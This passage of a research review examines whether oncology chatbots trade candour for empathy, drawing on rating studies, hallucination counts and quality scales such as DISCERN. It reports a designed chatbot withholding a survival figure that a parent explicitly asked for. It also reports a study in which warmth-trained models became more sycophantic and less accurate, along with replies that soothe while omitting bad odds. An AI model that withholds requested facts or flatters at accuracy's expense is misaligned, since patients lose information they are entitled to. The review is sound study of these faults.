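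The reviewers could pool 13 of the 15 studies, which together showed a difference of 0.87 standard deviations in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20). They equate this to about two points on a ten-point scale. A newer meta-analysis, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, 2026), gives a difference of 1.02 from four studies, but it adds little independent support because some of the same studies are in both reviews.

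Pooling studies makes the estimate more precise, but it can't correct a weakness the studies share. Fourteen of the 15 studies in the review by Howcroft and colleagues used unvalidated measures of empathy, often a single question, and the reviewers judged the risk of bias serious in six and moderate in the rest. None of these measures requires a rater to consider whether a comforting reply left something out.

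### With real patient messages, the result depended on who was rating

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, used a fairer comparison than a public forum. They collected 4,257 written consultations between cancer patients and 17 oncologists in China and had GPT-4 answer the same messages. Patients wanted something explained, such as a symptom or a scan, in 2,364 of the consultations and help with a treatment decision in the other 1,893. Three oncologists and a panel of 20 people undergoing cancer treatment judged the replies. The table, calculated from the published counts, shows the share of replies each panel rated "great" or "excellent" for empathy.

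| Type of message | Panel | Oncologists' replies | GPT-4's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Oncologists | 6% | 76% |
| Explanation | Patients | 62% | 57% |
| Treatment decision | Oncologists | 30% | 47% |
| Treatment decision | Patients | 70% | 17% |

The oncologists on the panel found GPT-4 more empathetic for both types of message. The patients preferred the human replies, slightly for explanations and strongly for treatment decisions. Most studies of chatbots' empathy have used clinicians or other stand-ins as raters, so this disagreement is a reason to doubt that their scores reflect how patients would feel.

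Patients also trusted GPT-4 less on treatment decisions. They rated 93% of the oncologists' replies as at least moderately trustworthy, but only 51% of GPT-4's. On completeness, the figures were 88% and 65%. The oncologists on the panel judged about 97% of both sets fully complete. Patients evidently found something lacking that the specialists did not, but Bai and colleagues did not record what it was. It could have been the outlook, a clear recommendation or an answer to a side question.

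GPT-4 was at a disadvantage because the oncologists already knew many of the patients, while it had only the messages and could not ask for more information. Bai and colleagues suggest that patients may also have struggled to find the key point in its long replies.

The paper describes two errors that would have given patients too hopeful a view. A patient who had had breast cancer wrote about persistent back pain, and GPT-4 attributed it to muscles or joints, where a physician would have considered whether the cancer had spread. GPT-4 also suggested antidepressants for someone with late-stage cancer who was losing weight, though the weight loss was more likely a sign that the disease was advancing. The paper doesn't report the empathy scores for these two replies or how many of GPT-4's errors were too hopeful.

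### What raters respond to

A reply could score higher on empathy because it acknowledges the patient's feelings, because it is long, or because it is reassuring. Only reassurance directly affects candour, since it can make the outlook seem better than it is. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) provides the best evidence on which of these matters. The researchers reused 65 questions and replies from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023), an earlier Reddit study covering all of medicine. Each of 1,454 US adults read one question and one reply and imagined being the patient. The researchers told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, whether or not this was true.

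| Average empathy (1 to 5) | Told that a physician wrote it | Told that a chatbot wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's replies | 3.65 | 3.30 |
| Physicians' replies | 2.58 | 2.33 |

ChatGPT's replies scored higher under either label, but the label changed scores by about a quarter to a third of a point. *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication*, a review, reports a similar effect in nine studies of emotional support with 6,282 participants. Changing the label doesn't change the facts in a reply, so an empathy score can change while candour stays the same. Ratings of quality and trust followed the same pattern as empathy ratings, which suggests people formed one general impression of a reply and used it to answer every question.

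Eleven research assistants also scored the replies, without knowing their source, for 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). Five of these features appear below. The effect size is the gap in standard deviations.

| Feature | ChatGPT | Physicians | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Listens and responds to the individual | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
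| Encourages follow-up | 2.71 | 1.61 | 1.44 |
| Validates feelings or expresses concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassures | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

ChatGPT scored higher on ten of the 13 features, and its lead was smallest for reassurance. Most of its advantage in empathy may therefore come from features that don't change what an answer says about the outlook, such as seeming unhurried. This is an inference, because Ruben and colleagues combined reassurance with validation, praise and other features when they tested what predicted empathy. They also did not assess whether the reassurance was justified.

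One of their examples shows how a sympathetic reply can leave a question about survival unanswered. A 28-year-old feared having a narrowed aorta and had read that people not treated for it in infancy live to 35 on average. The physician explained that the figure applied to people who never get treatment and that the outlook was probably good. ChatGPT acknowledged the person's anxiety, described the condition and wrote that the long-term outlook depends on many factors, but did not mention the figure. The physician's reply was more informative, but it also promised that the person, whom the physician had never examined, would not "drop dead suddenly".

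Chatbots' replies are not necessarily more hopeful than doctors' either. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) classified the tone of every sentence in replies to 100 questions from a telehealth website, ten of them from its oncology section. Hope was among the three most common tones in 30 of the physicians' replies, 27 of GPT-4o's and 42 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Gemini's replies also expressed fear more often than the physicians' did. But the researchers counted any hopeful sentence, even one that truthfully told a patient that doctors had caught the disease early, so their figures can't show how much of the hope was false.

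### Patients found an optimistic doctor more compassionate

Research on doctors provides more direct evidence about optimism. *Communication of Bad News to Patients* describes a randomised trial from 2015 in which 100 patients at a supportive care centre watched videos of actors playing doctors who gave bad news to someone with advanced cancer. One version was more optimistic, but the doctor's posture and number of empathetic statements were the same in both. Patients rated the doctor's compassion from 0 (best) to 50 (worst), and the optimistic doctor scored 15, compared with 23 for the other.

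If patients judge written replies in the same way, a chatbot could score higher for empathy just by making the outlook sound better, and lower by stating the odds plainly. Researchers have apparently not tested this with chatbots. *Quality, Empathy, and Readability of AI Chatbot Responses to the Survivorship Needs*, a study of questions from young people with melanoma, includes lists of side effects among the features of replies that scored low for empathy. This is a hint of the effect, because side effects are bad news, but lists can also be off-putting for other reasons, such as jargon.

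Patients can also rate their doctors' communication highly and still misunderstand their prognosis. In *Expectations and perception of cancer treatment goals in previously untreated patients*, people starting chemotherapy gave high ratings to communication with their oncologists, yet more than 80% of those receiving palliative chemotherapy believed it might cure them. The oncologists may have been frank, since people can hear bad news and not take it in.

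### No study has compared empathy with disclosure

No published study appears to report chatbots' empathy scores separately for questions where the outlook is poor, or to test whether replies that disclose bad odds score higher or lower. Jiang and colleagues came close by scoring empathy on questions about prognosis alone, but they did not record which replies gave survival figures. Kokita and colleagues also scored empathy but not disclosure in their intensive-care study.

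Research on doctors has treated empathy and honesty as separate. *Elements of End-of-Life Discussions Associated With Patients’ Reported Outcomes*, a study of people with lung cancer, used one questionnaire to measure the oncologist's compassion and a separate question to check whether patients knew their disease was incurable. For chatbots, Chen and colleagues have published the data from their follow-up, so other researchers could pick out any questions about survival and check whether the most empathetic replies answered them.

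### Training models to be warm made them less accurate

The strongest evidence that warmth can make chatbots less truthful comes from outside oncology. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the facts. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies, meaning they gave the finished models further training on them. Finally, they asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers.

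| Questions | Extra errors by warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All plain questions | 7.4 |
| Medical exam questions only | 8.6 |
| Questions with an expression of sadness added | 11.9 |
| Questions with a wrong belief added | 11.0 |

Three checks suggest that warmth itself caused the extra errors. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, accuracy stayed about the same or improved. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so most had not simply become less capable. The warm models also gave shorter replies, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

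The results for sadness and wrong beliefs are the most relevant to cancer. A frightened person who writes "I'm sure the chemo will cure me" may be expressing both. When questions combined an emotion with a wrong belief, the warm models had an error rate 12.1 points higher than the originals.

This does not show that the chatbots patients use have the same fault. The models were from 2024, and a company can train a model for warmth and accuracy together. The tests also counted wrong answers to factual questions, but a chatbot that comforts someone and leaves out the odds may state nothing false. When the researchers asked for warmth in a prompt, as Chen and colleagues did with Claude, instead of training the models for it, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent.

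### Can a reply be both kind and candid?

Doctors' training in how to break bad news assumes that a reply can be both empathetic and candid. In the worked example from the first section, the non-answer began "I am so sorry you are facing this." The candid reply could open with the same sentence and still give the same odds. A rater who scored only empathy might then give both replies the same mark, though only one answers the question.

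There is some evidence for this view. Most patients Nahm and colleagues asked found it helpful to hear all three scenarios, including the worst case. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, specialists rated Claude's replies the most empathetic and about as accurate as GPT-4's, so their ratings showed no trade-off between empathy and accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but they consider it an open question whether this would preserve both warmth and honesty.

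Some patients may not want both empathy and honesty. In *Anticancer Treatment Goals and Prognostic Misperceptions among Advanced Cancer Outpatients*, 61.8% of patients wanted their oncologist to find a way of maintaining hope when discussing the prognosis, and 16.9% considered keeping hope more important than hearing the truth. The first wish is compatible with honesty, but patients who put hope first might find any reply that gives the odds unkind, however gently worded.

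## Do the studies show false hope or missing bad odds?

Published studies contain clear examples of both false hope and missing bad odds, but apparently none has measured how often chatbots leave out survival odds that a patient asked for or make the outlook seem better than it is. The evidence on omission comes mostly from a few replies. There are more figures for false claims, but these figures, like the error classes used by Jiang and colleagues, combine hopeful errors with bleak or neutral ones.

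### A parent asks whether a son will survive

The clearest non-answer comes from a chatbot whose designers wanted it to avoid statistics. Silva, Pinto and Reis (2025), in *Communicating With Children With Cancer*, describe a Portuguese-language chatbot that helps parents talk to a child who has cancer. In August 2024 they asked it, ChatGPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot two questions. The first was how to explain cancer to a child. The second, written as if by a parent, asked how likely their son was to survive stage 4 osteosarcoma, a bone cancer.

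ChatGPT gave a five-year survival rate of around 15% to 30%. Copilot gave about 27%, and explained that about 27 of every 100 people are alive five years after diagnosis. Both added that every case is unique and told the parent to ask the boy's doctors for a more accurate assessment. Neither said outright that most people with this diagnosis die within five years, but both were reasonably candid, because a parent could work that out from either reply.

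The researchers' own chatbot gave no figure. It replied that looking for answers in numbers is natural, but every case is unique. It also said the parent needed to trust the son's "wonderful, dedicated team", about which it had no information, and focus on keeping him comfortable.

Silva and colleagues compared the replies on readability, relevance, consistency, informativeness and naturalness. They judged ChatGPT's reply the most informative, but praised the emotional support and natural tone of their own chatbot's reply, and concluded that their chatbot outperformed the others for these families. They gave no scores, they were judging a product they had built, and two questions are too few to rank chatbots. The published text may also be unreliable. ChatGPT's reply about survival ends with advice on explaining cancer to a child that nearly matches Copilot's reply to the other question,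 probably because of a copying error.

The study provides little evidence on whether language models leave out bad odds. The researchers built their chatbot with Dialogflow, a Google platform on which developers define the topics users may raise and link each one to a response. They write that the chatbot avoids statistics and potentially distressing data, so the missing figure was a design choice. Both language models in the comparison gave a figure. But the study does show that a team of engineers and psychologists preferred the chatbot's non-answer to the language models' candid replies.

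### Was it right to withhold the figure?

Silva and colleagues argue that giving survival figures directly may not suit parents facing such a distressing diagnosis, especially without professional emotional support, because not all of them are emotionally ready. They cite research which found that parents feared what they might discover online and preferred to hear from a professional they trusted. The concern is reasonable, because a chatbot can't see the parent's face or know whether anyone else is in the room. A parent also can't forget the figure after reading it, but can always get it later.

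But this parent named the cancer and its stage and asked for the likelihood of survival, which is about as clear a request for a figure as anyone could make. Some parents may ask hoping for good news and not be ready for the real answer, but a chatbot can first ask whether they want figures, much as Stockler and colleagues advise doctors to do. The researchers' chatbot already asks for the child's age before it explains cancer, so its designers could easily add such a question.

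If parents should hear the figure from someone who can support them, as the researchers argue, a chatbot should send them to that person. ChatGPT and Copilot both did. The researchers' chatbot told the parent to trust the team but did not suggest asking the team about survival, and it offered further help only with treatment and day-to-day care.

Withholding the figure may not protect the parent for long either. Silva and colleagues cite research in which health made up 13% of Google searches by parents of children with cancer, compared with 5% in the general population. A parent who gets no answer from one chatbot can find the figure elsewhere, perhaps with less explanation. Parents who aren't given the figure can also imagine something worse than the truth. The chatbot's own advice for a 12-year-old is to try not to leave out any information, because children of that age can do the same.

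### Missing rates of success and recurrence

Omissions are harder to identify when nobody has asked for the odds. In *Assessing ChatGPT’s Educational Potential in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy*, the surgeon who complained that ChatGPT had not discussed the chances of success or recurrence was correct. ChatGPT listed seven advantages of radiotherapy, such as sparing healthy tissue and avoiding an operation, but did not say how often it controls the cancer. Its reply on follow-up care mentioned scans to detect a relapse early, but not how common relapse is. Another reply said palliative therapy relieves symptoms and improves quality of life in advanced cancer, but did not say that it is not meant to cure.

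However, the researchers wrote the eight questions after asking colleagues what patients often ask in consultations, and none was about survival, recurrence or the chance of a cure. Most of the gaps are not strictly omissions, because the questions did not require the missing facts. The reply about radiotherapy's advantages comes closest to a true omission, although that question was only about the advantages.

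The gaps were probably not due to chance, because the researchers put each question to GPT-4o five times in 2024 and found no substantial differences in content or length. They also showed the replies to 30 patients who had finished radiotherapy six weeks earlier, and 26 agreed that the information was accurate and relevant. But none of the seven statements the patients rated was about whether anything was missing.

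### Fewer invented facts, but more non-answers

Developers can reduce invented facts by making a chatbot answer only from a trusted source. The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant passages and the model then writes its reply from them. Nishisako, Higashi and Wakao (2025), in *Reducing Hallucinations and Trade-Offs in Responses in Generative AI Chatbots*, tested this with 62 questions in Japanese about cancer. They built six chatbots by pairing both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with the website of Japan's Cancer Information Service, with Google search results and with no source at all. They instructed all six to admit when they did not know the answer.

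The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if it contained invented names, incorrect information or unsupported claims that could cause medical harm. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

| Source and model | Questions answered, of 62 | Answers with a hallucination | Share of answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Information Service, GPT-4 | 22 | 0 | 0% |
| Cancer Information Service, GPT-3.5 | 30 | 2 | 7% |
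| Google, GPT-4 | 30 | 8 | 27% |
| Google, GPT-3.5 | 50 | 14 | 28% |
| No source, GPT-4 | 62 | 23 | 37% |
| No source, GPT-3.5 | 62 | 25 | 40% |

The chatbot with no hallucinations answered only about a third of the questions. Declining was reasonable for many of the others, because the researchers had deliberately chosen 31 questions that the Cancer Information Service website did not cover. But the chatbot also failed to answer 9 of the 31 questions the website did cover. GPT-3.5, using the same website, answered eight more of those questions but hallucinated twice.

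Declining to answer only partly explains why GPT-4 hallucinated less with the trusted website. On the 31 questions that the website covered, GPT-4 with no source answered all 31 and hallucinated in 12, while GPT-4 with the website answered 22 and hallucinated in none. Declining explains more of the improvement with Google. GPT-4 with Google hallucinated on 13% of all the questions, compared with 37% with no source, but it answered fewer than half of them.

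The 62 questions covered clinical matters and daily life in general, so the study does not show how the chatbots would handle survival questions alone. The chatbots could easily refuse those too, though. A survival rate depends on the type and stage of the cancer, and if the software fails to find the right passage, the chatbot will decline to answer even though the figure is on the website. Across all six chatbots, 116 replies were non-responses, and only 18 of those added anything, such as advice to contact a doctor or a cancer support centre. Nishisako and colleagues describe the failure to use available information as a technical problem that developers need to fix.

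Some of the hallucinations were hopeful. When asked which mushroom is most effective against cancer, three of the six chatbots named turkey tail, although the researchers found no good evidence for this. Others, such as a hospital that doesn't exist, had nothing to do with hope. The study also counted as a hallucination a warning that eating a lot of sugar might make a cancer grow, which is more likely to frighten a patient. The study does not report separate counts for hopeful and frightening claims.

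### Invented treatments in 2023

One of the best-known early figures has the same limitation. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information*, Chen, Kann and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) how to treat breast, prostate and lung cancer. (This is not the team behind the empathy studies.) They wrote 26 diagnosis descriptions and asked about each in four ways, making 104 prompts. Three oncologists compared each reply with the main US cancer guidelines. In 13 replies, ChatGPT recommended at least one treatment that was not part of any recommended approach.

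These were mainly targeted drugs, immunotherapy and local treatment for advanced disease. Doctors often use local treatment, such as surgery, to try to cure a cancer that has not spread, so recommending it for advanced disease could suggest that a cure is possible when it isn't. A recommendation for immunotherapy that doctors don't advise might also give someone false hope, but the published results do not show how promising the replies made it sound.

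Only 3 of the 13 replies with invented treatments answered prompts that described the cancer as advanced, out of 20 such prompts. Nine were about localised cancer, and one answered a prompt that gave no stage. Local treatment for advanced disease therefore probably appeared in no more than four of the 104 replies. The 13 replies are good evidence that ChatGPT invented treatments in March 2023, but not that it offered false cures in 12.5% of replies.

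The wording of the prompt may have mattered. ChatGPT invented a treatment in 6 of 26 replies when asked "What is the treatment for" a given cancer, but in only 1 of 26 when asked for a treatment recommended by the guidelines. Patients are more likely to use the first wording. They would also struggle to spot an invented treatment, because every reply that recommended anything included at least one correct treatment.

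The scoring could not show whether a reply left out bad news. A reply did not have to list every suitable treatment, and the oncologists did not score whether it said the disease was incurable. A reply that recommended the right chemotherapy for advanced lung cancer would pass even if it left the reader expecting a cure.

### When the question contains a mistake

False hope can also come from the patient. For example, a patient might ask a chatbot how soon they can return to work after palliative chemotherapy has cured them. The question contains a false presupposition, because palliative chemotherapy is very unlikely to cure them, and a candid reply has to correct this before answering the rest.

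Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cancer-Myth*, tested whether models correct false assumptions in questions about cancer. They began with 994 common myths and had three models write questions that took the myths for granted. Each model then answered its own questions, and GPT-4o checked whether the answer corrected the myth. The researchers kept the questions on which the model had failed completely, balanced the topics, and had cancer doctors remove unsuitable questions. They then tested a wider group of models on the 585 questions that remained.

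| Model or system | Mistakes fully corrected |
|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% |
| MDAgents, in which several models play doctors and discuss the case | 2.2% |

These percentages are low partly because the researchers had selected questions that models got wrong. They planned to have each model write three questions per myth, or 2,982 questions per model. If each model wrote that many, GPT-4o failed completely on about 29% of its own questions, Claude on 14% and Gemini on 13%. The models may fail less often on ordinary patients' questions, because the researchers gave them examples of difficult questions to imitate.

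The results are also weak evidence of false hope, because many of the mistakes are pessimistic. The models did worst on questions in which patients assumed that a side effect was inevitable or that no treatment was possible. In one example, the companions of a 70-year-old woman with advanced lymphoma have said that she will get no treatment. The sample reply does not correct this and describes palliative care, although doctors can treat advanced lymphoma and sometimes cure it. Such a reply could lead a family to give up on treatment that might have saved the patient.

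Other questions are closer to false hope. In one, a relative asks whether a hepatitis B vaccination will help an uncle recover from liver cancer, which it can't. In some, the person asking underestimates a risk or assumes that someone without symptoms can't have cancer. None of the six named categories covers patients who overestimate their chance of a cure, so the study does not show how often chatbots leave that belief uncorrected.

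Models do much better when asked directly about a myth. *Using ChatGPT to evaluate cancer myths and misconceptions* (2023) reports that experts rated ChatGPT's answers to 13 questions about common myths as 96.9% accurate. The two studies used different questions and models, so their results aren't exactly comparable. But the gap suggests that a chatbot can correct a myth when asked about it and still accept it when a patient's question assumes it is true.

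### Alternatives to chemotherapy

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Meta AI and Grok ten leading questions on each of five subjects. They designed the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, according to BMJ's *Substantial amount of medical information provided by popular chatbots inaccurate and incomplete* (2026). In their study, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, they classed half of the 250 replies as problematic, meaning that a lay reader who followed them without professional guidance might choose an ineffective treatment or come to harm.

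The results for cancer were better than average, but still not good. *AI chatbots are giving people alternatives to chemotherapy, study finds*, NBC News Clone's adapted copy of a news report, reports that over a quarter of the replies were potentially harmful. Five chatbots each answered ten cancer questions, so that is at least 13 of 50 replies. With only ten questions, one or two unusually leading ones could account for much of the total.

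One question was which alternative therapies treat cancer better than chemotherapy. The chatbots warned that such therapies lack scientific support and can be harmful, but then listed acupuncture, herbal medicine and special diets. Some named clinics that offer alternative treatment. One chatbot listed Gerson therapy, whose practitioners discourage chemotherapy. The researchers call this false balance, because it gives scientific and unscientific claims equal weight.

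The list of alternative therapies gives false hope even if the warning is accurate, because a patient who dreads chemotherapy could read it as a set of real options and refuse a treatment that might prolong life. The replies did include the bad news about these therapies, so the problem was not simply omission. The question also assumed that better alternatives exist, and the chatbots should have rejected that assumption, as with the questions in Cancer-Myth.

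The figure of over a quarter does not describe ordinary conversations about cancer. The researchers acknowledge that not all real questions are adversarial and that their approach may have overstated how common problematic replies are. They also counted some replies as problematic for being incomplete rather than false. They tested chatbots from early 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse.

The same news report gives an example of the opposite fault. Michael Foote of Memorial Sloan Kettering, who also worked on the 2023 treatment study, describes patients who arrived in tears because a chatbot had told them they had 6 to 12 months to live, which he calls "totally ridiculous". This anecdote somewhat supports the worry about people reading survival figures alone, but the harm he describes came from figures he considered wrong.

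### Are doctors more candid about what treatment can achieve?

A fault in a chatbot's reply matters more if doctors would have done better. For *What oncologists tell patients about survival benefits of palliative chemotherapy* (2008), Audrey, Abel and colleagues recorded 37 first consultations between people with advanced cancer and nine oncologists in south-west England. They examined what the oncologists said about survival benefit, the extra time that chemotherapy might give. UK guidelines at the time put this at up to two months for the typical patient with non-small cell lung cancer.

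| What the oncologist said about extra time | All 37 patients | 23 patients who accepted chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| A figure, such as "about four weeks" | 6 | 3 |
| An idea of the timescale, such as "a few months extra" | 5 | 5 |
| Something vague, such as "buy you some time" | 18 | 14 |
| Nothing | 8 | 1 |

In 26 of the 37 consultations, the oncologist was vague about how much longer chemotherapy might help the patient live, or did not mention it. Fifteen of the 23 patients who accepted chemotherapy did so without clear information about this. The oncologists were much more candid about cure, telling all 37 patients that it was not possible, but this is partly because the researchers had excluded two consultations in which someone mentioned a possible cure.

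One patient asked about life expectancy and survival benefit and said he was happy to have figures. The oncologist replied that chemotherapy could really help some people's cancers and helped many with their symptoms, but gave no figures. Silva and colleagues' chatbot gave a very similar reply about osteosarcoma. The oncologist's reply was not obviously kinder than a figure, and the patient accepted chemotherapy without the information he had asked for.

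Another oncologist did better with a patient who did not want to discuss her prognosis. The oncologist explained that the average gain from treatment was a few months, that some people gained a year or two and that others gained nothing. The patient learned what the treatment could achieve, including the bad odds, without hearing how long she was likely to live. Audrey and colleagues recommend similar wording. They also found that some patients did not want statistics, so an oncologist who gives no figure may be following the patient's wishes.

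Written information also left out survival gains. NICE, which advises the National Health Service on treatments, included them in its guidance for professionals but not in the versions for the public. If raters used public versions like these as the reference standard, they would not mark down a chatbot answer for omitting the gain.

These results don't show that chatbots are more candid than doctors. Only a few patients or relatives in the 2008 study asked directly about extra time, whereas a chatbot is usually answering a question. Extra time from treatment is also different from total survival, and a doctor may say more at a later appointment. ChatGPT and Copilot gave the parent in the Portuguese study a figure when asked, but this was only one question to each chatbot. A fair comparison would require asking doctors and chatbots the same questions and recording which of them gave the odds.

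### Which faults have a measured rate?

The table lists what each study counted. The percentages and counts are not comparable across studies, because some used ordinary questions and others chose questions likely to cause mistakes.

| Study | Fault | Number | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Non-answer about survival | 1 of 3 chatbots, on one question | Scripted chatbot, August 2024 |
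| *Assessing ChatGPT’s Educational Potential in Lung Cancer Radiotherapy* | No rates of success or recurrence | One surgeon's comment on 8 replies | GPT-4o, July 2024 |
| Nishisako and colleagues | Non-answer although the source covered the question | 9 of 31 questions | GPT-4 with a trusted source, 2024 |
| Nishisako and colleagues | Hallucination, hopeful or not | 23 of 62 replies | GPT-4 with no source, 2024 |
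| Chen and colleagues (2023) | Invented treatment | 13 of 104 replies | GPT-3.5, March 2023 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Mistaken belief not fully corrected, hopeful or bleak | 72.8% of questions chosen for difficulty | Gemini 1.5 Pro, published April 2025 |
| Tiller and colleagues | Potentially harmful reply about cancer | Over a quarter of 50 replies to leading questions | Five chatbots, February 2025 |
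| Audrey and colleagues | Vague or missing survival benefit | 26 of 37 consultations | Human oncologists, published 2008 |

No study has measured how often chatbots leave out survival odds when a patient gives the type and stage of the cancer and asks for them. Nor has any measured how often chatbots combine true statements into too hopeful a picture, or fail to correct a patient who believes that palliative treatment will cure them. Studies have recorded false promises of a cure only as single examples, such as Bard's error about supportive care, or within broader counts of mistakes. They give no separate rate for overly bleak errors either, so we don't know whether chatbots more often make the outlook seem too good or too bad.

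## Where do the scoring scales fail to measure honesty?

Nobody has measured these rates, partly because researchers often score chatbots with scales designed for leaflets and websites. DISCERN, EQIP, the JAMA benchmarks and the Global Quality Scale are among the most common, and researchers still use them on current chatbots. *Reliability and readability of five large language models in answering patient-oriented questions* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) applied all four to replies about rectal prolapse in July 2026. *Quality, transparency, and readability of artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Ying, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did the same a month later for fibrous dysplasia, a bone disorder. Neither condition is a cancer, but cancer studies use the same scales.

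### What DISCERN rewards

According to *DISCERN* (1999), which introduced the DISCERN scale, an expert panel drew up the criteria from material on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome. The scale has 16 items, each scored from 1 to 5. Items 1 to 8 cover the text's aims, relevance, sources, dates, balance and treatment of uncertainty. Items 9 to 15 cover how each treatment works, its benefits and risks, what happens without treatment, quality of life, alternatives, and help with decisions. Item 16 is an overall rating.

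*The DISCERN Handbook* (Charnock, 1998) states that raters can't use the instrument to judge accuracy, because that would require checking other sources. On item 10, a text earns a 5, the top score, if it mentions any benefit of each treatment it describes, regardless of how large the benefit is or who is likely to get it. One model answer that earns a 5, for an unnamed condition, is "For most people, the treatment will provide a complete cure within a few weeks." Item 11 applies the same rule to risks, and item 12 requires only one clearly described outcome of going without treatment. A reply about advanced pancreatic cancer could therefore earn a 5 on all three items for stating that chemotherapy can ease pain, that it can cause tiredness, and that the cancer will probably grow without it.

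Three other items have some bearing on candour. For item 3, raters check whether the text addresses questions readers might ask, so they could mark down a reply that avoids the question. For item 6, Charnock writes that a text should be honest, but also warns raters about "shock tactics" and alarmist presentation. A plain survival figure is not alarmist, though some raters may feel it is. For item 8, raters give credit for admitting uncertainty, and a reply can earn much of that credit by saying that nobody can predict what will happen to one person.

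DISCERN does detect crude false hope. Its handbook illustrates the lowest rating for balance with a publication about a skin treatment that relies on one patient's "miraculous" cure and promises "stunning and permanent results". A measured, truthful reply that leaves out the odds has none of these warning signs.

### EQIP, the JAMA benchmarks and the Global Quality Scale

EQIP appeared in 2004 as an alternative to DISCERN. McCool, Wahl and colleagues (2015) compared the two in *Evaluating Written Patient Information for Eczema in German* and found that seven of EQIP's 20 items concern language and design. Others cover benefits, risks, alternatives and quality of life, but none covers accuracy or what happens without treatment. McCool and colleagues list one DISCERN item under accuracy, although the DISCERN handbook rules out using the scale to assess it.

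*Measuring quality of patient information documents with an expanded EQIP scale* (2008) added 16 items to the EQIP scale. *Reliability of Medical Information Provided by ChatGPT* (Walker, Ghani and colleagues, 2023) used this longer version to score GPT-4's answers on pancreatic cancer and four other conditions. The longer version has separate items for benefits and risks expressed in numbers, and it comes closer than any of the other scales to requiring an answer to give the odds.

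| What raters check | DISCERN | EQIP, 20 items | EQIP, 36 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of treatment | Any benefit | Yes | Yes, in words and in numbers |
| Risks of treatment | Any risk | Yes | Yes, in words and in numbers |
| Uncertainty | Yes | No | No |
| What happens without treatment | Any outcome | No | No |
| Likely outcome, such as survival | No | No | No |
| Whether stated facts are true | No | No | No |

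A survival figure would earn little credit even on the longer EQIP, because it describes neither a benefit nor a complication of treatment. A reply could earn a point for stating how many months chemotherapy adds on average. A statement that most people with this cancer die within two years clearly fits only a general item about covering all relevant issues. Each item is worth one point, so giving the numerical benefits of treatment earns the same credit as including the issuing body's logo.

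ChatGPT scored 17 out of 36 for pancreatic cancer. It earned both points for numbers but missed the point for defining the purpose of treatment, which it earned for the other four conditions. That could be a serious omission, because doctors treat some people with this cancer to cure them and others only to prolong life or relieve symptoms. Walker and colleagues don't explain why it missed the point. They also turned every EQIP item into a question for the chatbot, so their test couldn't show what ChatGPT leaves out unprompted.

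The JAMA benchmarks cover only a text's authors, sources, dates and interests, not its medical content. They come from a 1997 editorial by Silberg, Lundberg and Musacchio, *Assessing, controlling, and assuring the quality of medical information on the Internet*, which argued that online medical information should meet the standards already applied to print. Ying and colleagues point out that a visible citation doesn't establish that the source is sound or that it supports the claim.

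Raters using the Global Quality Scale give each reply one overall mark instead of scoring separate items, and *Assessing the readability, quality and reliability of responses* describes a 4 as good quality and useful. Raters can take off marks if they notice that a reply leaves out the odds, but they aren't instructed to check for this, and readers of the study can't tell why a reply got a 3.

### Two answers about a father's chances

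Suppose someone writes, "My dad has pancreatic cancer and it has spread to his liver. What are his chances?" Both replies below are invented. The first uses Johns Hopkins Medicine's figure for average survival after a late-stage diagnosis, which is about one year.

| Answer | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| Careful | I'm so sorry. Doctors can rarely cure cancer of the pancreas once it has spread. On average, people live for about a year after this diagnosis. Some die within a few months, and a few live for several years. Chemotherapy can shrink the tumours and ease pain, but it often causes tiredness and sickness. Nobody can say exactly how things will go for your dad. His oncologist can tell you more about his case. |
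| Warm | I'm so sorry that you and your dad are going through this. It's clear how much you love him, and it's natural to feel frightened. Chemotherapy can shrink the tumours and ease pain, but it often causes tiredness and sickness. Without treatment, the cancer is likely to keep growing. Treatments are improving, and some people live longer than their doctors expected. Nobody can say exactly how things will go for your dad. His oncologist can tell you more about his case, and you don't have to face this alone. |

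Every medical statement in both replies is accurate. The replies give the same information about chemotherapy, uncertainty and the oncologist, so any difference in score comes from their other content. The illustrative scores below follow the handbook's instructions, but another rater could reasonably choose different ones. Neither reply states its aims, so item 2 does not apply. The table leaves out DISCERN's overall rating because it depends on the rater's general impression.

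| What the rater scores | Careful answer | Warm answer |
|---|---|---|
| DISCERN 3, relevance | 5 | 3 |
| DISCERN 8, uncertainty | 4 | 4 |
| DISCERN 10, benefits | 5 | 5 |
| DISCERN 11, risks | 5 | 5 |
| DISCERN 12, no treatment | 1 | 5 |
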